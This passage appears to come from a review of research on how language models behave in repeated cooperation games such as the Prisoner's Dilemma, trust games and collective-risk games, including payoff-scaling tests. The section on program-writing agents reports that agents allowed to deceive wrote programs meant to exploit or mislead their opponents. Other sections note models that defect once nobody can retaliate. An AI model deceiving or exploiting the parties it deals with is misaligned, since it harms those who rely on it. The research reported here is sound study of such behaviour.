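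Cooperation declined with longer histories of past rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92 per cent of the time when given two past rounds and 21 per cent when given 80. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate fell from 51 to 10 per cent. Cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or above in the other ten combinations. With no history, most models cooperated little, as expected of players that cannot reciprocate.

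To test whether the length of the prompt caused the loss of cooperation, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in view but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. In the trust game, this restored much of the lost cooperation in all five models tested, which indicates that the models were reacting to the defections in the history. Old defections stayed visible for 80 rounds and prompted new ones, which were then added to the history.

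This also reconciles the result with Chen's finding that memory increased trust. D's record was mostly good, so remembering it gave the models reason to trust D. When copies of a model produce the record, a few early defections can lead to many more. Perret and colleagues' trusting agents avoided this by overlooking many of their partners' errors.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds in view, its cooperation rate in the trust game rose from 35 to 100 per cent. The researchers selected the examples for their reasoning and not for the choice that followed, but 98 per cent of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

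Asking models to reason before they chose often made the decline worse. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 7 per cent of the time with written reasoning and 100 per cent without it. This fits a 2025 finding by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. A model that works through the payoffs of a single round will find that giving nothing is the dominant strategy, but this reasoning ignores later rounds, which matter when the game will almost certainly continue.

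Extra reasoning seems to reduce cooperation in some models and games, but not in all. Affonso tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, and it cooperated 39.3 and 39.8 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without thinking and 26.5 per cent with it. The most trusting models in Chen's game also reasoned before acting.

### Writing programs for games with readable code

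In the theory of program equilibrium, people write the programs, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could write them instead. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

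They then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play on its behalf. Each program received the opponent's code when it ran, and between matches the model could read the opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could use deception. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a player gains one point for each coin collected, but the other player loses two points if the coin is their colour.

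The deceptive agents wrote more programs meant to exploit or mislead, but did not clearly outscore their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate which type of agent would spread if types with higher payoffs became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over the population.

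The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and mostly settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat, which need only the history of play. None of this required a proof search like FairBot's. The models can evidently read strategic code and adapt to it, but the main experiments can't show how much of the cooperation depended on reading it, because they included no comparison in which the code was hidden.

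### Do these models maximise expected utility?

An unusual utility function could explain much of the models' behaviour so far. Claude Opus 4.6's utility might depend partly on how its partners do, and GPT-5 Nano's only on points. A stricter test is to multiply all the payoffs by the same positive number. This only changes the unit of utility, so an expected-utility maximiser whose utilities are the stated payoffs should play as before.

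Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran this test on five models in 10,000 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, multiplying the payoffs by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. All five models changed their behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, with cooperation rates between 37 and 45 per cent. Grok 4.20's rate ranged from 27 to 91 per cent.

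If something besides the payoffs affects a model's choices, those choices could change when all the payoffs are scaled up. A fixed bonus for cooperating, like Kuipers's, matters less as the payoffs grow, and Qwen3-235B did cooperate slightly less at larger scales. But Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated much more at larger scales, which a fixed bonus cannot explain.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) varied the risk of catastrophe in a game with six players. Each player has 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. When all six pay an equal share, each keeps 20 for certain. When nobody pays, each expects to keep 40 × (1 − p). The value of p should therefore matter, because everyone paying is better on average than nobody paying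 if p is above 1/2, and worse if it is below.

Four of the five models paid about 20 at every positive risk, whether p was 0.1 or 0.9. A strong aversion to risk could explain this, since someone who dreads losing everything may pay 20 to avoid even a small chance of it. It can't explain what happened when p was zero and paying protected nobody:

| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk when told that only its own cash matters |
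|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 |

Four models paid when no one could benefit, so concern for the other players doesn't explain the payments either. Even with the instruction about cash, only GPT-5.6 Luna paid much less at a risk of 0.1 than at 0.9.

When asked separately, all the models except Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 usually identified which strategy had the higher average payoff and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept paying the same amount in the game. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, found a similar gap in older open models, which predicted how different kinds of people would behave in a trust game but did not reliably follow those predictions when playing those people.

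For most of the models and settings tested, these results refute the narrow claim that the models maximise their own stated payoff. They also make the broad claim unattractive. A utility function that rewards paying an equal share would fit the base results, but a modeller would need a different function for each prompt and each scale of payoffs, which is the excessive flexibility Binmore complained about. It is simpler to say that the models often follow a default, such as an equal split, that the situation triggers. Huynh and colleagues use "default" to mean a pattern of behaviour, not a known process inside the model.

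### Wording and training data

The base prompt in the collective-risk game said that the group "must" reach the target and twice hinted at an equal split. Huynh and colleagues removed the hints in one condition and the moral language in another, and most models contributed about as much as before. Stating a selfish goal in the prompt had a much larger effect than either change when the risk was zero.

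In Han and colleagues' experiment, each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish, but this sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. When every payoff was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more when called selfish than when called cooperative. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 did so at larger payoff scales too. The models' sensitivity to payoff scale also varied with the language of the prompt, but the Chinese and Arabic versions described the goal slightly differently, so language may not be the only cause.

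Another explanation is that models' training data contain a great deal about these games. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, asked 20 models what share of the money a trustee would return. After repeatedly feeding a model's predictions back to it as new data, they found that GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human pattern, in which trustees return 37 per cent on average. But the prompt cast the model as a behavioural economist studying this experiment, so GPT-4.1's predictions may reflect published results. The method also mainly measures how a model predicts trustees will behave, not how trustworthy the model itself is.

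Recall cannot fully explain how the models play, because models that were presumably trained on much of the same literature play so differently. Affonso used neutral letters for the choices, so the models could not just pick the one labelled "cooperate", and cooperation still varied enormously between them. Affonso attributes the differences to the further training each developer applies. This is plausible, but developers do not publish enough about their training for outsiders to test it.

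### From small games to deployed agents

In most of these games, the coins and years in jail exist only in the prompt, and a model loses nothing by playing badly. The sensitivity to scale makes extrapolating to real stakes especially risky. If Grok 4.20 can go from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating when someone multiplies the payoffs, its behaviour with small imaginary payoffs is weak evidence of how it would handle a customer's savings.

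What a deployed agent pursues depends partly on who writes its instructions, as the effect of the sentence about cash suggests. A supplier dealing with a company's purchasing agent therefore has to judge both the model and the company's instructions, which the supplier may not be able to see.

Testing a model against copies of itself can hide other problems. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When one copy of Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round and the others had left no margin for a shortfall. Mixing models can also increase cooperation. In Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game, one copy of Qwen cooperated almost all the time when it played with four copies of Claude, but gave nothing when it played with its own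 copies.

Trust games are better at revealing a model's weaknesses than at showing that it can be trusted. If a model pays to prevent an impossible catastrophe, or defects as soon as nobody can retaliate, an operator should look for the same weakness in its real work. Passing shows only how that version of the model behaved with those partners and that prompt. To learn whether an agent would honour trust, a tester would have to give it access or money that it could misuse, vary what it stood to gain, and repeat the test whenever the developer replaced the model.
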